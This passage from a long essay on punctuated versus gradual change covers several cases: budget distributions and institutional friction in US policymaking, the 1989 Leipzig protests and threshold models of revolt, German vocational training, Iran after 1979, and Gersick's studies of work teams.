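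Limited attention should produce a different pattern, because officials can follow only a few indicators and so ignore most problems for years. When they can no longer ignore a problem, they may respond all at once to everything they missed.

Institutional friction should have a similar effect. This is the set of rules, costs and habits that stop an organisation from responding to new information until pressure is large. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, illustrate it with Social Security, the American public pension system. After major amendments in 1939, Congress made only two very minor changes in a decade, although two presidents urged reform and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In 1950, it raised benefits by 77%. Real spending had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, but grew by 25% in the next and 37% in the one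 after that.

Jones and colleagues compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates together until the pressure becomes too great. Their equation for a system with friction is

R = βS − C

Here R is the change in policy, S is the signal that something needs to change, β is the benefit of responding to it and C is the cost of acting. Policy does not change until the benefit exceeds the cost.

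To compare the resulting patterns, they use kurtosis, which measures the shape of a distribution:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²

where x is a single change and μ is the average change. Raising to the fourth power gives extreme changes a very large weight. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, however wide or narrow it is. A higher value usually means that there are more tiny changes and more huge ones than in a normal curve with the same spread, and fewer in between.

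A calculation shows that more friction in the equation produces the predicted shape. Suppose βS follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and friction is the same for cuts and increases. With no friction, policy follows the signals exactly and kurtosis is 3. With friction of 1, policy stays the same in 68% of years and kurtosis rises to about 12. With friction of 2, policy stays the same in 95% of years and kurtosis is about 96.

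But pressure doesn't build up in the equation as it does in the earthquake. Each year's decision depends only on that year's signal, so a problem that Congress ignores one year adds nothing to the pressure the next. Friction makes even the largest changes a little smaller, but they stand out because it shrinks most of the others to zero. A high kurtosis is therefore not evidence that pressure builds up during the quiet years. For Social Security, the evidence for a build-up comes from the bills, commission reports and presidential demands of the 1940s, not from the distribution of spending changes.

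### From elections to budgets

Jones and colleagues predicted that kurtosis would rise with friction, the difficulty of reaching a decision. They ranked the systems from least to most friction: the stock market, elections, news coverage, congressional hearings, specialist coverage of Congress, presidential orders, laws and budgets. Their data sets contained 305,486 observations in total.

| Series, in order of expected friction | Kurtosis |
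|---|---|
| Stock market, daily returns | 7.6 |
| Presidential elections | 5.9 |
| Senate elections | 4.5 |
| House elections | 3.7 |
| *New York Times* stories on politics | 10.2 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 |
| House hearings | 29.3 |
| *Congressional Quarterly* stories | 23.5 |
| Presidential executive orders | 9.8 |
| Laws passed | 23.8 |
| Federal spending, 1800–1994 | 59.6 |
| Congressional budget authority, 1947–2000 | 85.3 |

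Every value is above 3. The average is about 6 for markets, elections and news coverage; about 23 for hearings, specialist coverage, orders and laws; and 72 for the two budget series. This broad pattern fits the friction theory well.

The order within these groups fits less well. Executive orders have a lower kurtosis than newspaper coverage, and laws have a lower kurtosis than hearings, although passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. Jones and colleagues expected House elections to be the most punctuated of the three kinds of election, because voters know least about the candidates, but House elections have the lowest kurtosis.

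Kurtosis is also fragile because a few extreme values can dominate it, so Jones and colleagues left out all changes of more than 1,000%. As a check, they fitted curves directly to the tails of each distribution. The elections fell into the predicted order by this method, and laws had a more stretched tail than hearings or executive orders. The two methods agree on the broad contrast between news coverage and lawmaking but differ on several of the finer comparisons.

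The series also measure different things. An election result can change only within a limited range, while a small programme's budget can easily triple. The series on laws records the number passed on each topic, so the Social Security reform of 1950 counts the same as a minor amendment. The difference between elections and budgets probably comes partly from what the researchers counted and partly from friction.

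An exponential curve, in which the frequency of changes falls by a constant proportion with each equal increase in size, fitted everything except budgets. This was a further problem because friction should increase both stability and extreme changes, whereas in exponential curves more extreme changes mean less stability. Only a power law, which has a much fatter tail, allows both to increase, and Jones and colleagues concluded that budgets follow one.

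That conclusion depended on a narrow margin. For increases in budget authority, the power law accounted for 99.0% of the variation in the plotted points and the exponential curve for 98.4%. For cuts, the exponential curve fit slightly better. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) later warned, in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, that plots of this kind can mislead researchers about power laws. Bryan Jones co-wrote both papers, so the warning partly corrects the earlier method. Budget changes still have fat tails, but their exact shape is uncertain.

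Budget cuts were less extreme than increases. Jones and colleagues suggest that governments rush into new areas but withdraw from old ones cautiously, perhaps because the people who benefit can slow the cuts. Percentages exaggerate the difference, though. A programme that doubles and then returns to its original size grows by 100% but shrinks by only 50%.

### Other countries

If American institutions caused the pattern, countries that make decisions differently should have different distributions. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared several decades of records from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Friction increased at later stages of policymaking in all three countries, so the ranking of stages was not unique to the United States.

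In the same year Bryan Jones and a larger group published *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, which compared countries in Europe and North America. They proposed that a power law describes budget changes in both parliamentary and presidential systems. The warning about plots applies to this proposal too. Workman and Thomas (2024) note that researchers have since found the general pattern of small changes and occasional large ones in authoritarian regimes as well.

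This wide reach is good evidence that budgets follow a punctuated pattern, but it makes institutional friction less convincing as the main cause. Denmark has a single-chamber parliament and no separately elected president who can veto a budget, yet small, medium and large changes in public spending occur in similar proportions there and in the United States. Limited attention could explain the similarity, since officials in every country have limited time. But the similarity in the totals also hides large differences between categories of spending within each country, which leads to the main objection to the method.

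### Mixing the calm with the volatile

Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking*, points out that the usual test assumes the signals reaching government follow a normal curve, because incrementalism produces a normal curve only if they do. Desmarais found that the spread of such signals, including answers to survey questions about public opinion, changes from one period to another. Officials who responded to them in exact proportion, with no friction, would make small changes in calm periods and large ones in turbulent periods, so data combining the two periods would have fat tails.

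The same thing can happen when researchers combine different programmes, and a small example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose 90% of budget changes come from calm programmes, whose changes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% come from volatile programmes, whose changes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5. The average change is zero in both groups. The average fourth power of a normal variable is three times its standard deviation to the fourth power, so

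kurtosis = 3 × (0.9 × 1⁴ + 0.1 × 5⁴) ÷ (0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 5²)² = 190.2 ÷ 11.56 ≈ 16.5

Changes of more than three standard deviations are also about ten times as common as in a single normal distribution. Yet none of these programmes has a punctuated history, because each is either calm or volatile throughout, and its changes have a kurtosis of exactly 3.

Government programmes differ in how predictable their spending is. A pension system pays millions of people fixed amounts, so its spending is easy to predict, while spending on disaster relief depends on the weather. Measuring changes in percentages widens the gap between programmes, because an extra $20 million triples a $10 million programme but adds only 0.2% to a $10 billion one.

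Mixing stable and volatile programmes could explain a kurtosis as high as 85, but only if the volatile group is small. If volatile programmes account for 10% of the changes, kurtosis stays below 30 however volatile they are. If 2% of the changes come from a curve 12 times as wide as the rest, kurtosis is about 84. The budget authority series covers about 56 programmes, so a single extremely erratic one would account for nearly 2% of the changes.

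The kurtosis is the same whether those 2% all belong to one programme or are spread evenly, with each programme having one extreme year in about 50. In the first case, the other 55 programmes could be entirely incremental, while in the second, almost every programme has a punctuated history.

Jones and colleagues knew that combining programmes was a compromise. They explained that political scientists have no common unit for measuring policy change, and that the records of any single policy are too short to study alone. A series as short as 54 years cannot have a kurtosis above about 52, however extreme its largest change, so researchers can't compare one programme's kurtosis directly with the 85 for all programmes combined.

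The series on total federal spending partly answers the objection. It follows one national total from 1800 to 1994, so its kurtosis of 59.6 can't result from mixing programmes, though it might result from mixing years of war and peace. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics*, examined the American national budget from 1791 to 2010 and found three periods of pure incrementalism, during which spending grew exponentially. Wars or economic collapse separated these periods. Spending deviated by smaller amounts within them but soon returned to its path.

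This is a punctuated pattern in a single series, so it can't be an artefact of pooling programmes. It also weakens the case for friction. If spending leaps because a war has begun, the government may be responding in proportion to a very large signal, as Desmarais suggests. In the equation, S would then be very large and C would have little effect.

Researchers close to the theory have reached a similar view of friction. *Are Political Systems Poised between the Order of Friction and the Chaos of Urgency?* concludes that neither limited attention to new information nor institutional friction, separately or together, is likely to account for the fat tails in budgets. It instead proposes shifts in collective urgency, in which a society suddenly agrees that something else must come first. This explanation is plausible for a war, but testing it in most other cases requires measuring urgency before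 the budget changes. Otherwise, any large increase could be taken as proof that people felt an urgent need for it.

Desmarais similarly urges researchers to measure the inputs to policy instead of assuming a fixed shape for them. This is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the signals a government receives. Jones and colleagues rejected news coverage, an obvious candidate, because journalists often follow what policymakers are already doing.

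### Better measures

Many researchers have replaced ordinary kurtosis with L-kurtosis, which is much less sensitive to a few extreme values because it involves no fourth powers. The calculation starts with four changes drawn at random and ranked from lowest to highest. It takes the gap between the highest and the lowest, subtracts three times the gap between the middle two, and averages the result over all possible draws. Dividing this average by twice the average gap between two randomly drawn changes gives the L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a normal curve and cannot exceed 1.

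Workman and Thomas value L-kurtosis because it allows comparisons across institutions and periods, but they report considerable recent debate about whether it measures what the theory describes. A central peak and fat tails both raise it, so one number combines two features that can change separately.

Kaplaner and Steinebach suggest a different measure in *Why we should use the Gini coefficient to assess punctuated equilibrium theory*. Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally income is divided among people, but it can also measure how unequally policy change is divided among months or years. It is 0 if the same amount of change happens every year and approaches 1 if all the change happens in a single year. A budget that changes by the same amount in one year out of every ten, and stays flat in the others, scores 0.9. Kaplaner and Steinebach consider the Gini coefficient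 more intuitive and more precise than either form of kurtosis.

The Gini coefficient is easier to interpret and works reasonably well for a single programme with 50 years of records, but it does not solve the problem of mixing. The sizes of changes drawn from one normal curve have a Gini coefficient of about 0.41. In the example with 90% calm changes and 10% volatile ones, the coefficient is 0.41 within each group but 0.52 for the combined data. Researchers would still conclude that change was more concentrated than it was in any one programme. They can avoid this only by calculating the coefficient for each programme before comparing them.

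Kurtosis, L-kurtosis and the Gini coefficient also do not depend on the order of a budget's annual changes. A programme with ten large changes in a row, followed by 40 quiet years, gets the same scores as one with the same large changes spaced five years apart. Jones and colleagues looked for long runs of large changes in their data and thought them uncommon, but did not examine each programme in detail.

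Runs of small changes may be the bigger problem. Baumgartner (2012) plotted annual changes in about sixty categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2008, and described those between −5% and +15% as extremely minor adjustments. These changes form the huge central peak of the graph, which represents stability. A programme that grew by 15% every year would double in five years and quadruple in ten, but each annual change would still fall within that peak.

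## Germany: the fall of communist rule in 1989 and a century of vocational training

Small steps can transform institutions as well as budgets. Over about a century of mostly minor changes, Germany's vocational training system came to serve very different people from those it was meant for. Communist rule in East Germany, by contrast, ended in one of the fastest political collapses in modern Europe.

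### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt against communist rule, and the authorities crushed it. The country had no more mass demonstrations until 1989, according to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). That year, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December. The marches grew out of weekly prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* estimates the crowd at the church on 4 September at about 1,200.

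| Date in 1989 | Usual estimate of the crowd in Leipzig |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 2 October | 8,000 to 25,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 |

The decisive evening was 9 October. According to the online history *9 October in Leipzig*, 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, but no order to intervene came from Berlin and they eventually withdrew. Nine days later Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, lost his posts. According to the journal APuZ (2019), 500,000 people demonstrated in East Berlin on 4 November, and the Wall opened five days later. Wielgohs and Schulz (1990), in *Reformbewegung und Volksbewegung*, write that only six weeks after Honecker's fall the ruling party, the SED, itself asked parliament to remove its monopoly on power from the constitution.

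Almost every account says that 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, but that figure is a guess. Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, traced it to four activists in a church office who needed a number to give journalists. One suggested 50,000, another 90,000, and they settled on the midpoint. Opp and a colleague later measured the area where people had stood, 41,500 square metres, and estimated from photographs that each square metre held three or four people, which gives a total of between 124,500 and 166,000. In a survey of Leipzig residents a year after the march, 26% said they had taken part that evening, which corresponds to roughly 130,000 people.

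Neither method is exact. The crowd may have been thinner in places, and some people may have falsely claimed to have taken part because the event was famous, although Opp's team had them answer on a form they sealed in an envelope. But a crowd of 70,000 would have meant only 1.7 people per square metre, so the true number was probably a good deal higher.

The later figures are no more reliable. A media contact in Berlin told the activists that each crowd had to be bigger than the last, so they reported bigger numbers. The steady rise in the usual estimates therefore partly reflects journalists' expectations. If 130,000 people marched on 9 October, the crowd had grown at least fivefold in a week, unless the estimates for 2 October were also too low.

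### Ten people deciding whether to protest

Hardly anyone foresaw the fall of communist rule, even in the opposition. When opposition leaders met in Leipzig on 24 September, they expected their movement to grow slowly, perhaps with a long period of underground work (Pollack, 2019). They agreed to meet again on 22 October. By then the protests had grown to 300,000 people and Honecker was out of office.

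The economist Timur Kuran thinks that revolutions will always surprise people in this way. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, so a government can seem unshakeable when most of its citizens want it gone. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied the idea to Eastern Europe, where people had misled each other about how much support a revolt would have. Kuran had a question about this added to an opinion poll in early 1990, and about three-quarters of East Germans replied that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Once people know the outcome of an event, they usually exaggerate how predictable it was, so the real surprise was probably even greater.

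The theory relies on the threshold, a concept that the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the share of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. Kuran's example has ten people with these thresholds:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%

The first person protests whatever the others do, which brings protest to 10%. Nobody else is willing to join at that level, so it stops there. Now suppose that the second person has an unpleasant encounter with an official, which lowers their threshold from 20% to 10%. They join, and protest reaches 20%. That is enough for the third person, who brings in the fourth, and the cascade continues until 90% are protesting and only the tenth person is still at home.

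The average threshold in the group fell only from 47% to 46%. A far bigger change can have no effect. Suppose instead that the six people with thresholds between 30% and 80% all drop to 20%. The average falls to 26%, but still nobody will join when only 10% are protesting, so the protest doesn't grow.

This is hidden accumulation in the full sense, because people's readiness to protest changes during the quiet period. But even if everyone answered honestly, an opinion poll would be a poor guide to when a revolt will start. An observer would need to know nearly everyone's threshold for protesting, and many people can't know their own until they have to choose whether to join.

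A cascade can also start without any change in thresholds. In Kuran's original group, protest by 90% of the members would sustain itself. If the second person happened to get caught up in a march one evening, others would join until protest reached that level.

Lohmann gives a different ten-person example that leads to a similar conclusion. A revolt succeeds if at least three people take part. Success is worth 1 to everybody, and each person has a private cost of protesting, drawn at random between 0 and 1. People join if their chance of making the difference is greater than their cost. Three outcomes are consistent with these rules. In the first, nobody protests and the revolt has no chance of success. In the second, each person protests with a probability of 3.6%, and the revolt has about a 0.5% chance of success. In the third, each person protests with a probability of 28%, and the chance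 of success is about 57%. People's grievances are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations of each other differ. A sudden revolt therefore does not prove that anger had been growing.

Kuran argues that a crowd makes protest safer and more acceptable, whereas Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, treats the 42 Monday demonstrations held between 1989 and 1991 as a source of information about how bad the regime was. Once people had learned this, the marches provided less new information and slowly died out. The basic threshold model doesn't produce this decline, because protest stays at 90%. However, the marchers had also won most of what they wanted, which is a simpler reason to stop.

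### Young people's secret answers

Unusually, there is evidence of private opinion from before the collapse. From the late 1960s, the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig asked young East Germans about their political beliefs, and the government kept the answers secret. The institute's director, Friedrich, published them after the regime fell, in *Mentalitätswandlungen der Jugend in der DDR* (1990). The table shows the results for apprentices.

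| Year | Identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism | Fully believed socialism would prevail worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | – | 46% |
| 1975 | 46% | 63% |
| 1979 | 33% | 50% |
| 1981 | 28% | – |
| 1983 | – | 47% |
| 1984 | – | 50% |
| 1985 | 14% | – |
| May 1988 (second column: 1988) | 13% | 10% |
| October 1989 | 6% | 3% |

Attachment to the official doctrine and confidence in socialism's future had both collapsed before the first march, so opinions were changing while the streets were still quiet. Attachment to the doctrine shrank from the 1970s onwards, while confidence in socialism's future held at about half until 1984 and then fell to a tenth in four years. Students changed their minds later than apprentices. The samples were not representative, and those of 1981 and 1985 included only young men, but these flaws could hardly produce a fall from 50% to 3%.

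Fear is a more serious problem. Friedrich thought that respondents trusted the promise of anonymity, but if they did not, some apprentices may have given safe answers in 1984 and honest ones in 1988. The figures would then partly reflect a decline in fear rather than a change in belief. Either change would lower thresholds in Kuran's model.

The country's leaders had access to much of this. In November 1988 Friedrich warned Egon Krenz, who would succeed Honecker, that young people were turning away from the state (*Einige Reflexionen über geistig-kulturelle Prozesse in der DDR*). On 3 October 1989 Krenz received another assessment, *Einschätzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR*, from Aurich, the head of the official youth league. It drew on the institute's surveys. The regime therefore knew more about its citizens' discontent than they knew about each other's, which qualifies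 Kuran's claim that East Europeans misled everyone. But it still could not tell how many of them would march on 9 October.

There were public signs as well. After the government stopped distributing the Soviet magazine *Sputnik* in November 1988, people wrote an estimated 200,000 letters of protest, according to Wielgohs and Schulz. In June 1989 the SED's leaders applauded the violent suppression of the Chinese student movement, and newspapers began receiving about ten times as many political letters as usual. Signing a letter takes less courage than facing armed police, so the threshold theory suggests looking for a rise in letters as an early warning.

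Opinion surveys from after the collapse are much less useful. Support for German unification rose from 48% in late November 1989 to 76% in early February 1990. Views changed so quickly that what people said in 1990 is weak evidence of what they had wanted a year earlier. Lohmann makes a related objection to Opp's survey. Its respondents already knew that the protests had succeeded when they were asked whether they had believed they could make a difference.

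Klein and Marx (2017), in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, used a computer simulation to study how people form estimates of the chances of change. In the simulation, societies with little mobility consistently underestimated their potential for change, and the regime's critics gradually formed higher estimates than their more contented neighbours. East Germany, which kept its people behind a wall, fits the first result. It fits the second less well, since even opposition leaders were planning for slow growth.

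### Moscow and the Hungarian border

Soviet troops put down the East German revolt of 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, giving East Germans a way to reach the West. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* names this mass flight and the demonstrations as the two main factors in the government's fall. Falling belief in socialism does not explain why the government fell that autumn. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, everyone has a favourite explanation of 1989: Poles and Catholics credit the Polish pope, and Germans and Hungarians credit the reformers who opened the border.

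The best argument for an external cause is that communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within months of each other. If discontent had built up separately in each country, the governments would be unlikely to have fallen at almost the same time. Soviet policy affected all of them at once, and protest spread across borders. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* cites the marches in Hungary in the spring of 1989 and the election victory of the Polish trade union Solidarity that summer.

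The most plausible account is that outside events determined when people responded and years of lost belief made the response so large. In Kuran's terms, the Soviet Union's unwillingness to send tanks lowered everybody's threshold, and the open border gave people a reason to act quickly. In August a member of a church group called for a national opposition movement because so many people were leaving. But an open border would have had little effect on a contented population. Nobody measured thresholds, so it is impossible to say how much the external and internal causes each contributed.

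### A training system that outlived its governments

In *How Institutions Evolve* (2004), the political scientist Kathleen Thelen found that Germany's crises in the twentieth century changed its vocational training surprisingly little. She was testing an idea Stephen Krasner proposed in 1984, that institutions change in crises and otherwise stay the same. If he was right, Germany should have remade all of its institutions several times that century.

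The system goes back to an 1897 law that set up compulsory chambers for artisans, such as bakers and locksmiths, and gave them the power to regulate apprenticeships and examine apprentices. The imperial government wanted the support of small independent craftsmen against the growing socialist labour movement. Unions had no say. Large engineering firms, which needed thousands of skilled workers, could train them but could not certify their skills.

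These firms spent decades building a system of their own. They opened training workshops, and from 1908 an industry committee worked to standardise trade definitions and courses. In the 1930s industry won the right to certify skills on equal terms with the craft chambers. In 1969 a West German law gave unions a formal role in supervising training. By then, unions and employers were working together in an arrangement that conservatives had designed partly to contain organised labour.

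The core of the system survived the fall of the empire in 1918, the Nazi takeover, defeat in 1945 and foreign occupation. Young people still learned a trade in a firm under common rules, and chambers still examined them at the end. Who trained and examined the apprentices hardly changed, but whose interests the system served changed greatly.

Industry won its right to certify skills under the new Nazi dictatorship, so not all the important steps came in quiet times. The Nazis completed a project that engineering firms had begun under the Kaiser, which supports Thelen's emphasis on continuity, but the upheaval may well have helped the firms get their way. We also can't tell from the history of one surviving institution how many others failed to survive.

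In 1990, as it prepared to join the Federal Republic, East Germany adopted the West German training law. The collapse of communist rule the year before had led to a change that abruptly replaced the rules for East German firms, while West German firms continued under the same rules as before.

### Four kinds of gradual change

Thelen developed a general scheme from cases like this in two edited books, *Beyond Continuity* (2005), with Wolfgang Streeck, and *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), with James Mahoney. The definitions below follow the later book, and the examples come from chapters of the earlier one.

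| Mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Britain dropped Keynesian economic policy for an approach already familiar in the City of London |
| Layering | New rules are added beside the old ones | France added a general social tax to the payroll contributions that had paid for its welfare state |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change, which alters their effects | American social programmes failed to adapt to new risks facing families |
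| Conversion | People use existing rules for a new purpose | French officials turned state powers once used to direct industry towards social and employment policy |

Vocational training went through at least two of these kinds of change. Industry layered its own system alongside the artisans', and the unions' entry converted the whole system to a new purpose. The 2010 book opens with another example, the British House of Lords, an assembly of hereditary aristocrats that survived the arrival of democracy by taking on a different role.

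Drift matters most for the study of stasis because the written rule doesn't change. If a law fixes a benefit at $100 a month and prices rise by 3% a year, the benefit loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. A researcher who counted amendments would record a decade without change. Institutional friction, which helps to keep budgets flat, can cause change as well as prevent it, because opponents can weaken a programme just by blocking updates to it.

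These modes describe what people do with rules but give little indication of how fast the rules change. Displacement can take decades or, as in East Germany in 1990, a few months. It is also easier to identify which of the four modes a case fits afterwards than to predict it. The scheme is therefore weak as a theory of when institutions change, but very good as a list of things to measure during a quiet period.

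### Critical junctures and slow undermining

Political scientists who emphasise sudden change often speak of critical junctures, short periods whose outcomes shape an institution for a long time. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan introduced the idea in 1967 to explain why European party systems had changed so little for decades. In 1968 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe added that the cause that creates an institution need not be the one that maintains it. In Germany, for example, fear of socialism helped create the training system, and cooperation with unions later helped sustain it.

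In 2007 Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen proposed defining a critical juncture by how much people's choices matter at the time, whether or not anything changes. By this definition, 1918 and 1945 could be critical junctures for German training even though the system survived both. This approach avoids the mistake of counting only the crises that led to change, but it makes the idea harder to test because a researcher has to show that a different outcome was possible.

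Neither junctures nor gradual modes explain why an institution survives one shock but collapses after another. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) offers an answer based on game theory, in which an institution lasts as long as following its rules is each person's best choice, given what the others do. That depends on conditions such as wealth or the relative strength of rival groups. People take these conditions, which Greif and Laitin call "quasi-parameters", as given from day to day, but the institution slowly changes them. An institution reinforces itself if these changes let it survive in a wider range of situations, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

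Suppose an institution can withstand any shock smaller than its safety margin, which starts at 30 points. If its normal operation uses up 2 points a year, people obey its rules for 15 years and then stop. The institution would withstand a 10-point shock in year 5, when the margin is 20, but not in year 12, when the margin is 6. If it instead gains 2 points a year, the same shock becomes less dangerous over time.

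Greif and Laitin's own examples include two medieval Italian cities, Genoa and Venice, that were both peaceful for a time. In Genoa, peace rested on a balance of power between rival clans. The resulting prosperity gave each clan the means and the motive to arm itself, and civil war broke out once an external threat had receded. Venice's institutions instead weakened the clans and so became more secure.

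The German training system can be read as reinforcing itself, because firms and workers who had invested in certified skills had good reason to defend the certificates, and unions came to want a share in running the system more than its abolition. East German socialism seems to have undermined itself. Wielgohs and Schulz write that the state promised rewards according to performance but in practice gave them out according to loyalty and connections. In 1989, more than 10% of East German graduates worked in jobs below their qualifications. Wielgohs and Schulz also argue that the state left its citizens so unused to acting together that discontent had to grow very large before anyone could mobilise it, which would explain why the revolt came so late and moved so fast.

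This reading is persuasive, but it was made after the event, and almost any institution that fell can be said to have undermined itself. To test the theory, researchers would have to name the relevant condition in advance and track it, much as the youth institute tracked belief in socialism without knowing how the figures would change.

### Iran's economy after 1979

An upheaval can also look like a turning point when it happens and leave little behind. Garoupa and Spruk (2025), in *Revolutions as Structural Breaks*, tried to separate lasting breaks from temporary ones, using the Iranian revolution of 1979. They drew on data for 66 countries from 1950 to 2015 to construct a "synthetic" Iran, a weighted average of countries that had no such revolution. The weights make the average follow the real Iran as closely as possible before 1979. The estimated effect in year t is the gap between the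 two afterwards:

gap in year t = real Iran − weighted average of the other countries

Garoupa and Spruk class a change as gradual if no clear gap opens, temporary if a gap opens and then closes, and structural if the gap stays open.

Iran's income per person, quality of institutions and legal limits on executive power all remained lower than in the synthetic Iran. Garoupa and Spruk tested whether gaps this large could arise by chance by repeating the analysis as if the revolution had happened in other countries or other years. An earlier study by Farzanegan, covering 1978 to 1988, estimated the loss at about $3,150 per person per year, or 40% of income.

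Garoupa and Spruk acknowledge that they can't fully separate the revolution's effects from those of the war with Iraq and international sanctions, which followed it. A lasting gap also doesn't mean that the new institutions kept holding back growth. If income fell 20% below a path of 3% annual growth in one bad year, then grew at 3% a year again, it would stay 20% below that path.

Even this revolution developed over a long time and left some things in place. During the shah's reign, the clergy gained money and social influence, and religious activists strengthened their networks while the government suppressed Marxist groups. The 1979 constitution kept some of the structure of the 1906 constitution.

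The classification works best for upheavals with a known date. It is harder to apply to the kind of change Thelen describes, which has no single starting year from which to measure a gap. Under its rules, a law that changed nothing could look the same for decades as one that began a slow, far-reaching conversion.

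## Do the cases share a mechanism?

In 1991 Connie Gersick argued that individuals, groups, organisations, sciences and species all change in the same way. Each has a "deep structure", made up of its basic parts and the basic activities that keep it going. During quiet periods, only adjustments that fit this structure succeed. A revolution dismantles it, and a new structure takes its place.

The argument explains both stability and sudden change. If the parts of a system depend on each other, changing one part alone usually makes things worse, so small changes fail and only a large one can succeed. People also resist change because they find it hard to imagine alternatives, fear losing what they have and feel bound by their commitments to others.

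Gersick (2019), in *Reflections on Revolutionary Change*, recalls that theories of this kind were emerging in very different fields at the time. But the researchers had borrowed from each other. Eldredge and Gould drew on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, and Gersick then used Eldredge and Gould to interpret her own observations of work groups. The similarity of their theories is therefore weaker evidence for a common cause than it would be if they had all found the pattern independently.

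### Eight teams with deadlines

For *Time and Transition in Work Teams* (1988), Gersick attended every meeting of eight project teams. The teams included students analysing a management case, bankers designing a new type of account and hospital managers planning a retreat. Their projects lasted from seven days to six months. The usual theory was that every group goes through the same stages in order: getting to know each other, conflict, agreement on rules, then productive work.

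Instead of following those stages, each team settled into an approach at its first meeting, kept it for about half the available time and then changed course. The hospital managers spent the first six of their 12 weeks trying to build a programme around trust, without deciding anything. They then chose a simulation about the problems of middle managers and decided to bring in a consultant to run it. They had talked about being "in the middle" at earlier meetings but had not seen how to use the idea.

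Ideas from the first half became useful once the team gave up its original plan, which looks like hidden accumulation. But the amount of work done did not determine when a team changed. Some teams reached the midpoint with a complete draft and others with almost nothing. The university team changed course halfway through its planned 14 weeks, although the project eventually took six months.

Coincidence is unlikely to explain why the teams changed course near their midpoints. Gersick formed the hypothesis by studying four teams and then observed four more. Three of these, the bank, hospital and university teams, met 4, 10 and 25 times. If each had been equally likely to change course at any meeting, the chance that all three would do so at the meeting nearest the midpoint would be 1 in 1,000. The leader of the remaining team ended its work at about the midpoint. However, Gersick decided from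 the transcripts when each change had happened, and by then expected to find it at the midpoint.

Gersick's study is probably better evidence about deadlines than about deep structures. Seers and Woodruff reported in 1997 that the timing in her model reflects how people pace a task under a deadline, not how groups develop. *Focusing on midpoint transitions* (Okhuysen and Waller, 2002), which used data from 80 experimental groups, treated time pacing as a way for members to stop, evaluate their work and consider other strategies. Species and bacteria have no deadlines, so their quiet periods must end for other reasons.

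Deep structure is also hard to identify before a revolution. A researcher can always call the features that survived "deep" and the ones that changed easily "superficial". In the 1972 theory of species, the deep structure would be the self-regulation of genes and development, which Eldredge no longer uses to explain stasis. Gradual change can also transform institutions, which Gersick thought only revolutions could do. German vocational training came to serve new interests without anyone dismantling it, and Wischnevsky and Damanpour found that many banks transformed themselves gradually.

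The same event can look revolutionary to some people and gradual to others. Taylor (1999), in *Making sense of revolutionary change*, asked members of an organisation to describe a revolution it had gone through. Senior managers tended to describe a break, while employees who managed nobody tended to describe a series of small changes. Weick and Quinn (1999) note that researchers face the same problem, because change that looks episodic from a distance may, close up, consist of frequent small adjustments that together alter a firm's structure and strategy.

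### Slow change at one level, fast change at another

Duran-Nebreda and colleagues use this difference between levels to explain punctuated change. They argue that slow change among connected units can trigger abrupt change in the larger system. As the sea rises, for example, flooding and insurance costs may gradually lead some people on the coast to sell their homes. If their neighbours follow, house prices could fall suddenly.

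They also cite a model of early human culture in which the more people learn a skill, the more likely it is that one of them will surpass the best living expert. Above a certain population size, improvements accumulate faster than people lose them. Slow population growth could therefore start a burst of new tools and art without any change in the human brain.

East Germany fits this account well, because private beliefs shifted for years before the government fell within weeks. In factory electrification and the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, abrupt changes in the parts added up to a smooth curve for the whole. A theory of levels has to explain why the whole changes abruptly in some cases and smoothly in others.

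The answer probably depends on how strongly the units affect each other. Suppose that each change sets off R further changes on average. One initial change then leads to a total of

1/(1 − R)

changes. That is 1 if the units are independent, 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. Independent jumps at different times add up to a smooth line, whereas closely connected units can turn a small event into a very large one. This makes the theory testable, but only if researchers can estimate R before the large event happens.

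Tëmkin's *Punctuated equilibria and a general theory of biology* offers a broader framework in which interactions are strong and fast within a level but weak and slow between levels. Tëmkin describes the theory as agnostic about specific mechanisms, so it is useful for organising research but can't show that all the cases share one.

### Avalanches among species

In 1993 the physicists Per Bak and Kim Sneppen described how an ecosystem might bring itself to the point where changes of every size occur. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, and usually illustrate it with a pile of sand. If someone keeps adding grains, the pile steepens until it produces slides of all sizes, without anyone setting the slope.

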